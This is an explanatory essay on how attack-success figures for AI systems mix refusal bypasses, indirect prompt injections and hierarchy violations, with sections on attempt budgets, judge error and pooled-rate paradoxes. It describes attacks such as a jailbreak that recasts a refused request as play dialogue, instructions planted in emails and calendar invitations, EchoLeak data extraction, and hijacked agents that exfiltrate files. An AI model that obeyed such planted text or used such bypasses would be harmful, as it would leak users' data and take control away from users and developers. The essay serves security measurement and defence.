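# How combining different kinds of attack on AI systems distorts risk estimates

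## Three kinds of failure and how they are counted together

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build products on such models by giving them instructions, documents and, increasingly, tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a program that runs code. A model that acts through tools is called an agent. People attack these systems mostly by writing text that makes the model do something its maker, the product's developer or the product's user did not want. They don't need access to the underlying code to do this.

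Researchers, companies and standards bodies publish figures on how often attacks on AI systems work and how serious they are. Many of these figures combine at least three different failures. A model may produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. It may act on instructions that an outsider hid in a document or message. Or it may let a less authoritative instruction override a more authoritative one. These failures differ in who attacks, who is harmed and what the remedy is, so a combined figure can mislead readers about their own risk, depending on what it includes.

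### One email assistant, three failures

Suppose an assistant reads a person's mailbox, summarises new messages and drafts replies. A laboratory trained the underlying model, and a software company, the developer, built the assistant on top of it. The developer also wrote the system prompt, the instructions that the application places before the user's messages. These instructions tell the model to deal only with email and to keep each summary under a hundred words. The user types requests, and the assistant also reads mail sent by strangers.

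Refusal bypass, or jailbreaking, happens when someone, usually the user, gets the model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user asks for a cruel message to a colleague, and the model declines. The user then presents the request as dialogue for a play, and the model writes it. The user wrote the attack and entered it directly, and it broke the developer's rule. Since the user got what he wanted, the harm falls on others, in this case the colleague and perhaps the companies whose names are on the product. The developer is best placed to fix this, by training the model further or filtering its output.

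Third-party injection, also called indirect prompt injection, happens when a model follows instructions that someone planted in data it reads. For example, a shop sends out a newsletter with a line telling the assistant to put it at the top of the day's summary. When the user asks for the summary, the newsletter comes first. The shop never accessed the assistant directly, and the user did nothing unusual and may never find out. The newsletter isn't offensive, so the assistant broke no content rule, but the user and the developer lost control over their own assistant. A thief could use the same mechanism to leak private data when the assistant searches a mailbox.

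The developer has the most control here, because the developer decides what the assistant may do after reading a stranger's email. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker (2025) uses this kind of email application to argue that around 95% of the time the real flaw is in what the application lets the model do. He hunts for these bugs and offers the percentage as a rule-of-thumb estimate.

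A hierarchy violation occurs when the model follows a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual ranking, in which the system prompt ranks above the user's messages, and the model should treat text returned by a tool as information, never as a command. Our user asks for every detail of a long email thread, and the model writes six hundred words although the system prompt set a limit of a hundred. Nobody attacked the system, and the only damage is a slightly larger computing bill. The laboratory can train the model to respect the ranking better, and the developer can cut long summaries short with a line of code.

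Direct prompt injection usually means that a user's own input overrides the instructions of the application's developer. Sometimes the user does this on purpose, for example by telling an email assistant to forget about email and write a school essay.

| | Refusal bypass | Third-party injection | Hierarchy violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Usually the user | An outsider | Anyone ranked below the instruction that loses, often without ill intent |
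| How it reaches the model | Typed into the conversation | Inside an email, web page or tool result | By any channel |
| Whose rule gives way | The laboratory's | The user's and developer's control of the assistant | The higher-ranked party's, often the developer's |
| Who bears the harm | People outside the conversation; the companies' reputations | Usually the user | The higher-ranked party, or nobody |
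| Who can fix it | Mainly the laboratory | Mainly the developer, by limiting tools; the laboratory in part | The laboratory by training, the developer in code |

### Why a model has no built-in line between instructions and data

The assistant may carry out instructions in an email that it was only meant to read. A conventional database can avoid this kind of mistake. A programmer can send it a command separately from the values the command should use, and the database engine will never run those values as commands. Programmers call this a parameterised query, and it is the standard defence against SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

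Language models have no equivalent. Before the model runs, the application joins the system prompt, the user's request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Only special markers show where one part ends and the next begins. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that the model's architecture does not separate the marked parts, so the model processes a hostile sentence in an email through the same mechanism as the developer's own instructions. David C likewise writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is only the next token to predict.

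Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and, in the same post, asked for something like a parameterised query, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, and that text in the data input could still override the instructions. In April 2023 Willison added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

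The markers have some effect, because laboratories train models to heed them. To measure how much the model's internal state depends on them, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical, neutral passages in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. It classified text in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% under markers that assigned the text to the user, so style had more influence than the markers. This result comes from one conversation in one open model, although Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in others. For the email assistant, it means that the model can give a line in a stranger's message the user's authority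 because the line sounds like the user.

David C concludes that developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged outsider can always talk into using its privileges, and design the rest of the system around that. It is less clear whether the weakness is permanent. Ordinary models represent instructions and data alike. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the numerical representation of data tokens, so that instructions and data differ from the model's first step. The paper reports better separation between the two, even without special safety training.

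Even separating speakers perfectly would not prevent many refusal bypasses. The user who wants a cruel message for a colleague is a legitimate speaker, and the model can identify him correctly and still have to decline. Some refusal bypasses exploit confusion about who is speaking, as Ye and colleagues showed with forged reasoning, but a user can also bypass a refusal by persuading the model or disguising the request.

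### Three names on three axes

The three categories describe different aspects of an attack. Refusal bypass describes the outcome, which is that the system produced forbidden content. Third-party injection describes the channel, with the instruction arriving inside data. Hierarchy violation describes the rule that was broken. One attack can belong to all three categories, just as one road accident can be fatal, happen on a motorway and involve speeding. A clerk who has to record that accident under a single heading will choose whichever seems most striking.

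Suppose a stranger sends the user of our assistant an email containing an instruction to open the next summary with a paragraph of abuse. The model would decline if the user asked for such a paragraph. The user asks for a summary, the assistant reads the email, and the abuse appears on the screen. Since the instruction came in by email, this is third-party injection. Text from a tool displaced what the user and the developer had asked for, which makes it a hierarchy violation, and the model wrote what its maker had trained it not to write, which makes it a refusal bypass. It is one email and one unpleasant morning. (The usual definition of a refusal bypass mentions a user because users write most of the text that causes one, but the outcome is the same whoever wrote it.)

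Something very close to this has happened with a real product. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers put instructions into the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant about his meetings, it read offensive content aloud to him. The researchers call the attack an indirect prompt injection, based on its channel, and classify the result as toxic content generation, based on its outcome. The assistant also gave the calendar entry priority over the user's question, which it should not have done. Only the refusal bypass depends on an assumption, that Google's model would have refused a plain request for the same words, which seems likely given how abusive they were.

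One name can also apply without the other. The newsletter example at the top of the summary involved no refusal, and neither, for the most part, did EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot that let an email's author extract data from the assistant's working context. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, classes EchoLeak as primarily an abuse of capabilities, because Copilot already had legitimate access to the data and the attacker only steered it. His scheme has one field for how the text arrived and another for whether it defeated a refusal, misused existing permissions, or did both. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between stages of an attack. The attacker first gets the text in front of the model and then overcomes the model's refusal, but can skip the second stage if the model would do the thing anyway.

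Text from outside can cause a prompt injection even when there is no attacker. In June 2024 someone built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from a software tool's documentation. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. In *Prompt injection*, his collected series of posts, Willison (2025) traced this to his own release notes, which included a sample command telling a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. He called it an accidental indirect prompt injection. It also counts as a hierarchy violation if the ranking means that a model must never follow commands in retrieved text, but not if a violation requires two conflicting instructions, unless the chatbot had also been given an instruction that ruled out the persona.

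### Where the names came from

These terms are muddled partly because different people coined or stretched them for different purposes. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which a sentence submitted to GPT-3 for translation contained an instruction to ignore the translation task, and the model followed it. Willison proposed the name prompt injection because the developer's text and the user's text were joined into one string, as in SQL injection. The company Preamble had found the weakness independently. McHugh, who works there, recalls that Preamble called it command injection. According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Preamble did not publicise the finding at first. In all these early cases the attacker was the person typing.

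*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks by someone other than the user. It introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot and test applications built on GPT-4. The routes it listed include web pages that a search retrieves, emails to an assistant, and text that a user copies from an attacker's site and unknowingly pastes into the chat. The last route is hard to classify because an outsider wrote the text but the user delivered it. Although the paper distinguished this new channel, its definition of prompt injection still included attacks that circumvent content restrictions, so refusal bypass remained under the same term.

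By March 2024 the two terms were so often confused that Willison (2024) published a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He wrote that prompt injection attacks applications that join trusted and untrusted text, and is impossible without that joining, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. He thought the most common result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an injection against an assistant with access to private mail could do serious damage. He also worried that a company might buy a detector trained on jailbreaks, which would catch a request for a dangerous recipe disguised as a grandmother's story but miss an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures.

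Willison conceded that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap a lot. Many products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and methods devised for jailbreaking can also break defences against injection. Even so, Sander Schulhoff, who runs Learn Prompting and the HackAPrompt competitions, wrote that a discussion with Willison, Goodside, Greshake and others had persuaded him to stop regarding jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection.

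Researchers still disagree about where jailbreaking ends and prompt injection begins. Hofer and colleagues distinguish the two by what the attacker wants. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection if the user's text imitates a higher-ranked speaker. A user who poses as the developer to obtain forbidden content is therefore jailbreaking under Hofer's definition and injecting under Ye's. Under Willison's, it depends on whether the application joined the user's words to a developer's prompt. Official taxonomies use different definitions again. Brodt and colleagues complain that prompt injection has become a "catch-all label" for attacks on these applications, and judging by the definitions above, they are right.

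### Three common totals

Readers who never see the individual attacks encounter these labels in three kinds of figure. One is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved in a test. If attackers pursue a hundred goals and achieve forty, the rate is 40%. How success is judged depends on the kind of failure. For third-party injection, Hofer and colleagues set up 80 pairs of an innocent task and a hostile goal, then used a program to check the simulated mailbox or bank account for the hostile action. Their two automated methods succeeded 45.2% and 24.1% of the time against a small open model. A test of refusal bypass has no simulated account to check, so a person or another model has to read the output and decide whether it is harmful enough to count.

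Such rates are often reported side by side, or in a single table cell. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) include a table of threats to generative AI in which prompt injection and jailbreaks share one row and one figure, roughly 50% success in ten tries. They warn that the table's figures do not support comparison between categories, but the warning does not cover combining two kinds of attack in one row.

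An incident count tallies events that somebody noticed and recorded. One incident can cover many attacks. In September 2022 a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and within hours or days a crowd of strangers hijacked it and got it to threaten the president, among other things. The AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) files Willison's account as a report under a single incident, the hijacking of the bot. A count can also mix different kinds of event. Brodt and colleagues analyse thirty-six cases, which include both researchers' demonstrations and attacks on real users.

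The third figure, the expert ranking, comes from specialists who rank categories of risk by importance. The best known is the top-ten list for language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. Zhang and colleagues note that prompt injection came first in two successive editions. As McHugh observes, the 2025 edition describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so the top category includes both the cruel message written for a play and the stolen sales figures.

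## When attack success rates can be compared

People usually quote attack success rates to compare attacks or models. A researcher reports that a new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 40% for an older one, or a company reports that its new model resists attacks better than the last. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when such comparisons are meaningful. They argue that many published comparisons are between unlike quantities or rest on poor measurements. Their examples are all jailbreaks, but the reasoning also applies to tests that mix jailbreaks with injections and hierarchy violations.

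### What a success rate estimates

Suppose that in a trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. These figures indisputably describe what happened in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better also assumes that the result holds for patients outside the trial and that three-year survival is the right measure, regardless of side effects and price.

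Chouldechova and colleagues use this comparison to show what a researcher assumes when he calls a jailbreak better because it scored 65%. The 65% describes the goals he tested, but he wants to know how likely the attack is to succeed across all the goals that matter. The measured rate is only an estimate of that probability, which the paper defines through a threat model with three parts. The success criterion specifies which responses count as system failures. The goal distribution gives the goals attackers pursue and how often they pursue each. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

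For an assistant that reads email, the criterion might be that private mail reaches an outside address. The goals might be stealing customer lists and password-reset links, weighted by how often thieves seek each. The conditions might be that the attacker can send the user email but can't see what the assistant does with it. A test only approximates all this, using a finite list of goals in place of the distribution and a judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded) in place of the criterion. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions.

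Chouldechova and colleagues give two requirements that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity requires that each test measure its own probability accurately.

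Running the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee that either requirement is met. If a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's questions, the unchanged benchmark no longer measures what it did before. Results can also be comparable when the procedures differ. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different questions in English and French, but the results are still comparable if both versions use the same definition of toxic speech. Using different procedures is useful for mixed attacks because no single procedure can test all of them. For example, an injection test needs a mailbox or web page where the attacker can write, which a jailbreak test does not need.

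The conditions of a test include how much the attacker prepared, which can change the success rate enormously. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested third-party injection against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, according to CAISI's January 2025 technical post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for the same model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back for the test. The 11% rate estimates the danger from someone who reuses a published attack, while the 81% rate estimates the danger from someone who develops attacks for the model they are targeting.

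### One try or 392

An attack success rate is the share of goals the attacker achieves, so it depends on the attempt budget, which is the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal. A model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own jailbreak with an established one on a chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The new method scored 0.89 and the established one 0.31. The new method kept the requests unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It drew eight responses with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring program chose the most promising response, and the goal counted as achieved if the judge accepted it. The established method refined its attack text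 over 500 steps and then drew a single response.

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries (p) and gets 392 tries (K) has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The scores of 0.89 and 0.31 are therefore not evidence that the new method is better, though it may be. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would count the older method as successful if any of 392 attack texts from its 500 steps worked.

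They also reran the experiment, drawing 49 responses per request at every setting. On the larger of the two chat models they tested, the chance of success on a single try stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting and moved only at the most random ones. The share of goals achieved at least once in 49 tries rose clearly as the settings became more random, because the successes were spread over more goals. Suppose attacks always succeed on twenty of a hundred goals and never on the other eighty. The success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If attacks instead succeed one time in five on each goal, the single-try rate is also 20%, but almost every goal is achieved at least once in 49 tries. Putting the average single-try rate into the formula therefore can't give a reliable many-try rate.

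Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as a deliberate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each allowed about 50 tries per goal, with a baseline of 160 plain requests tried once each. On a small Llama 2 chat model, the best method had a success rate of 0.88, most were below 0.6, and the baseline was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and got 0.83. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between 0.31 and 0.83 is far too large for the change of judge to explain.

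Two papers from 2026 confirm the effect of budgets with newer tests. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven jailbreak methods the same limit on responses from the attacked model and tracked how success grew up to 100 tries. After five tries on one small Llama model, a method that uses a second model to search for better wording had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for a method that resubmits random variants of the request. After 100 tries, the random variants led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Averaged over five models, another method ranked last of eight at one try, third at five and sixth at 100. Some rankings were stable, and one method came first at every budget. The 4.5-point lead after 100 tries is small, and the team warns against reading much into such gaps at a single budget, but the curves kept their overall shape when the team repeatedly redrew the set of requests.

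*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal on Vicuna, an older open model. A jailbreak that wraps the request in science fiction scored 32% with one response per goal, while one that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25. When the team allowed each method five responses per goal, the science-fiction jailbreak scored 66% and the rewriting method 16%. This change also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change in scores. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't repeat the experiment to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

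Injection behaves in the same way. CAISI tried five injection tasks once each and got an average success rate of 57%. With 25 tries at each, the average rose to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, 25 tries would almost certainly produce a success, so some of the attacks must almost never work however often the attacker repeats them.

He and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against tries, and some AI companies already report results for several numbers of tries when they release a model. Comparing attacks at equal numbers of tries still leaves out some of the resources they use. To reach 60% success on one model, one method needed a single response from its target but about 17 calls to a helper model, while another needed 13 responses and about seven helper calls. An attacker who fears losing his account will prefer the method that queries the target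 least. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that most jailbreaks have many adjustable settings, and that papers often report only the best one. It proposes reporting the gap between the best result and the average across all the settings tested.

### Which goals are on the list

Success rates can also mislead when the list of goals includes requests that don't break the policies they are meant to break. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI providers, in 16 categories such as adult content and political activities. Sent once, without any jailbreak, the requests already succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time depending on the model, and more than 80% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues attribute this to the requests themselves. One adult content request is for tips on using adult dating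 apps, which no provider forbids. Of the ten requests on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not. Chu and colleagues had reported the success rate above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

Swapping one sound list of harmful requests for another often changes attack success rates little, at least on average. He and colleagues tested their methods on two well-known lists, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. With one helper model, the success rates of five of the seven methods that rely on such a model differed by no more than 4.2 points between the two lists, and the other two differed by 8 and 12 points. Individual results varied more. One method scored 0% against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on HarmBench and 47% on JailbreakBench. With a different helper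 model, the same method scored 22% and 26%, so the zero may reflect that particular combination more than the benchmark.

Comparing attack success rates across categories is harder than comparing systems on one list of attacks. A model may fail more often on hate speech than on adult content because its training is weaker there, or because someone wrote more effective attacks for hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. Researchers have no accepted way to equalize difficulty, even among jailbreaks. It isn't clear what equal difficulty would mean for a jailbreak and an instruction hidden in an email.

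### Who decides that an attack worked

Even with the same goals and the same number of tries, a judge's mistakes can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. A judge can miss a real success or count a harmless response as one. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. If α is the true probability of success on a single try, a test will on average report

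reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two hypothetical systems against which attacks succeed half the time. For the first system, the judge correctly counts 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For the second, it correctly counts 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 0.60. A reader would conclude that the second system is much weaker. The judge's accuracy is 80% in both cases, so reporting accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

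Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) show in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that the choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. They attacked one Llama 2 and one Llama 3 model with the same method, collected 520 responses from each, and ran eight automatic judges on the same responses. One author also labelled every response by hand and found similar success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%. It detected 17 of the 22 real successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher rate, 7.7% compared with 3.5% for Llama 2, largely because it flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons.

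The labels come from one person, and the HarmBench difference could be chance given the number of comparisons. The other six judges put the two models within a point of each other. All eight judges found that a second attack beat the first by at least 58 points. Judge error therefore matters most when the systems have similar scores.

Judges sometimes disagree about an attack because they define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases gave it 96.0%, the highest score of eight attacks. A judge that also rates how specific and convincing the answer is gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The team read 50 responses from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. Wan and colleagues reviewed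 76 papers on attacking language models. Five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the others took theirs from earlier work or left it to the judge.

Giving an attacker more tries at each goal also gives the judge more chances to report a false success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless responses, with independent errors, would report success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 tries each, even if no attack ever worked. They also sent 50 plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. The judge that looks for refusal phrases reported success on every request, and the stricter judge on half of them. An informal reading by hand found that the model had given in on about 42%.

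If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can run the formula backwards:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two hypothetical systems, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which both equal 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the error rates from a human-labelled sample and calculate a margin of error for the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model's responses hold for another's.

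Mixed tests also combine scoring methods with different error rates. A program that checks a simulated account for the hostile action will seldom be wrong, while a judge of harmful text often is. Suppose that 2% of injections and 2% of jailbreaks succeed. The account check gives a rate of 2% for injections. A text judge that recognises 90% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes gives a rate of 6.7%. The system then appears more than three times as vulnerable to jailbreaks as to injections, entirely because of the judge's errors.

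### Pooling three kinds of attack

A pooled rate is a single success rate computed over several kinds of attack. It can be misleading even when every attack is tried once and judged correctly. In an invented example, two companies each test their system with 1,000 attacks. System A reads email, so its maker tests mostly injections. System B is mainly a chatbot, so its maker tests mostly refusal bypasses.

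| | Refusal bypass | Third-party injection | Hierarchy violation | Pooled | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A: attacks | 200 | 600 | 200 | 1,000 | |
| System A: successes | 8 (4%) | 120 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 148 (14.8%) | 11.3% |
| System B: attacks | 700 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | |
| System B: successes | 35 (5%) | 25 (25%) | 24 (12%) | 84 (8.4%) | 14.0% |

A resists every kind of attack better than B does, yet its pooled attack success rate is nearly twice as high. This happens without either company cheating or miscounting, because injections succeed more often than the other attacks against both systems, and A's maker tested six times as many of them as B's did. If each kind of attack counts for a third, A's rate is 11.3% and B's is 14.0%, so A ranks as the more resistant system, as it does for each kind of attack separately.

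Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) illustrates it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but in most of the departments in the example it admitted women at a higher rate. The overall rate favored men because men and women had applied to different departments. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces such reversals to the difference between averaging a measure across groups and computing it on all the cases combined.

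The choice of what to include also affects real benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models, and the average success rate was 68.3% as measured by the judge that looks for refusal phrases. Including the plain requests that the team sent for comparison lowers the average to 62.1%. Both figures are correct averages of the same experiment. Nguyen and colleagues point out that weighting every request equally also differs from weighting every category equally whenever the categories differ in size.

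Giving the three kinds of attack equal weight makes A and B comparable, but it doesn't reflect how often each kind occurs in practice. A company whose assistant reads thousands of strangers' emails a day and has a handful of trusted users does not face all three equally often. Attackers also differ in how much feedback they get and how soon they can try again. A user who wants a cruel message sees each refusal and can rephrase the request immediately. A shop that hides an instruction in its newsletter may never learn whether it worked, and has to wait for the next newsletter to try again. Giving both attackers ten tries in a test would therefore be unrealistic. Hierarchy violations often involve no attacker, and for these the relevant number is how often ordinary instructions conflict.

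### From success rates to losses

A company choosing between two systems ultimately wants to know how much damage to expect. This depends on the success rate, on how often each kind of attack arrives, and on what a success costs. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) writes the risk of a model as a sum, over kinds of user, conversations and outputs, of each combination's probability times its harm. A simpler version for kinds of attack is

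risk = sum over all kinds of attack of (exposure × success probability × loss)

Exposure means how often the deployed system meets that kind of attack, and loss is the average damage from one success.

C and D are two more invented systems. Against C, 2% of injections and 18% of refusal bypasses succeed. For D, the rates are reversed. In a test with equal numbers of each attack, both systems have a pooled rate of 10%. Suppose a firm uses one of them as an email assistant, and it faces 100 attempts of each kind. A successful injection leaks private mail and causes 100 units of harm, while a successful bypass produces an embarrassing paragraph and causes 1 unit.

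| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Email assistant: loss from injections | 2 × 100 = 200 | 18 × 100 = 1,800 |
| Email assistant: loss from bypasses | 18 × 1 = 18 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Email assistant: total | 218 | 1,802 |
| Chatbot without tools: total | 18 × 10 = 180 | 2 × 10 = 20 |

For the email assistant, attacks on D do about eight times as much harm as attacks on C. The last row describes a public chatbot that has no tools and no private data. An injection there does no harm because there is nothing to steal or operate, while a bypass counts as 10 units of harm because strangers will see it. In this setting, attacks on C do nine times as much harm as attacks on D. The two systems are the same in both settings, and a buyer who knew only the pooled rate would have no reason to prefer one over the other in either setting.

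Because attack success rates on C and D mirror each other, C has the lower expected loss when exposure multiplied by loss is greater for injections than for bypasses, and D does when it is smaller. With losses of 100 for an injection and 1 for a bypass, the email firm should switch to D only if it meets more than 100 bypass attempts for every injection attempt. To decide, it needs only a fair idea of whether its ratio is above or below 100.

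CAISI's five injection tasks show how much harm can vary within one kind of attack. In the mildest, the agent sends a harmless email to a stranger. In the worst, it emails the user's five largest files to the attacker, deletes the originals and delivers a ransom note. The average success rate of 57% includes both. CAISI observes that stealing large amounts of data and getting the agent to run a malicious program would both do great harm, but the data theft rarely succeeded, while the malicious program often did. It recommends looking at each task's success rate and impact alongside the average.

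The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, and exposure is the hardest one to find. Attackers favor attacks that work, so if it became known that D obeys hidden instructions, people would send it more of them. Losses don't always add up either, since stealing the same customer list twice does little more damage than stealing it once. The company also has to count exposure and success in the same units. If exposure is the number of attempts, the success probability has to be per attempt. If exposure is the number of attackers, each of whom keeps trying, the company needs the much higher probability that an attacker eventually succeeds.

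Injection is not always the more harmful failure. If a bypass could get seriously dangerous technical help from a highly capable model, it would do far more harm than a leaked mailbox. Even if such bypasses rarely succeeded, they would account for most of the total expected harm.

### When a pooled rate is legitimate

A single combined figure is legitimate when its weights are fixed, stated and matched to a particular deployment. Chouldechova and colleagues give the basis for this in their discussion of comparing categories of harm. If the goals in each category reflect the harmful requests that users actually send to a deployed system, the difference between two categories' rates shows how much more often the system complies with one kind of request than the other in ordinary use. It doesn't show that the system is inherently weaker in one category. The same reasoning supports combining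 the categories' rates, weighted by how often each category occurs.

Suppose a bank finds that 70% of the attacks on its email assistant are injections, 20% are refusal bypasses and 10% are hierarchy violations. With these weights, system A from the earlier example has a pooled rate of 0.7 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 15.8%, and B's is 19.7%. For a public chatbot where 90% of attacks are bypasses and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, the rates are 5.1% for A and about 6.4% for B. A's two rates differ by a factor of three, but each is a correct forecast of the share of attacks that will succeed in its own deployment, provided the test's attacks resemble the real ones. If some kinds of attack cause much larger losses than others, the bank should weight each kind by exposure times loss instead, which gives an index of damage and no longer a success rate.

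A company can also use one pooled rate to compare two systems without knowing its exposure, as long as it applies the same weights to both and one system is at least as good against every kind of attack. A never comes out behind B, whatever the shared weights, but which of C and D comes out ahead depends on the weights. The same applies to successive versions of one product. If a developer runs the same test on each release, a fall in the pooled rate means that fewer of those attacks succeed, but an update that turned C into D would leave the rate unchanged at 10%.

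Pooling attacks by outcome is sometimes more useful than pooling them by technique. If the email firm cares only about whether private mail reaches an outsider, it can define success that way and count every route, whether the instruction came from a stranger's message or from a user impersonating the developer. The tests will differ for each route, as the Canadian tests differ in English and French, but the definition of success is the same. The firm no longer has to weigh embarrassing text against stolen mail, though it still has to include the routes in realistic proportions.

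## How NIST, MITRE and academic taxonomies divide the attacks

Weighting a pooled rate by how often each kind of attack occurs in practice requires sorting the reported attacks and counting each kind. Several organisations publish taxonomies for this, but they define the categories differently, so the same reports can yield very different counts of prompt injections and jailbreaks.

Three events from the email assistant example show the differences: the cruel message written as dialogue for a play, the newsletter whose sender gets it to the top of the daily summary, and the overlong summary that an innocent user got by asking for every detail.

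### NIST's three editions

NIST publishes its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as voluntary guidance, meant to give other standards a common language. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), the edition labelled 2023 and released in January 2024, had separate sections for direct and indirect prompt injection but none for jailbreaking. Swaney (2024) summarised direct prompt injection as a user entering text that causes the model to do something unintended or unauthorised. This covers both a user who makes an email assistant write a school essay and one who makes it write a cruel message.

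Willison (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post named after the NIST report, objected that NIST had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. By his definition, jailbreaking a model outside any application is not prompt injection. The definition that Swaney summarised doesn't require an application, so NIST's classification was consistent with it. The two sides were using the same term for different things. But under the broad definition in the 2023 edition, a tally of direct prompt injections mixes users who obtained forbidden content with users who repurposed somebody's application, and separating them requires going back to the original reports.

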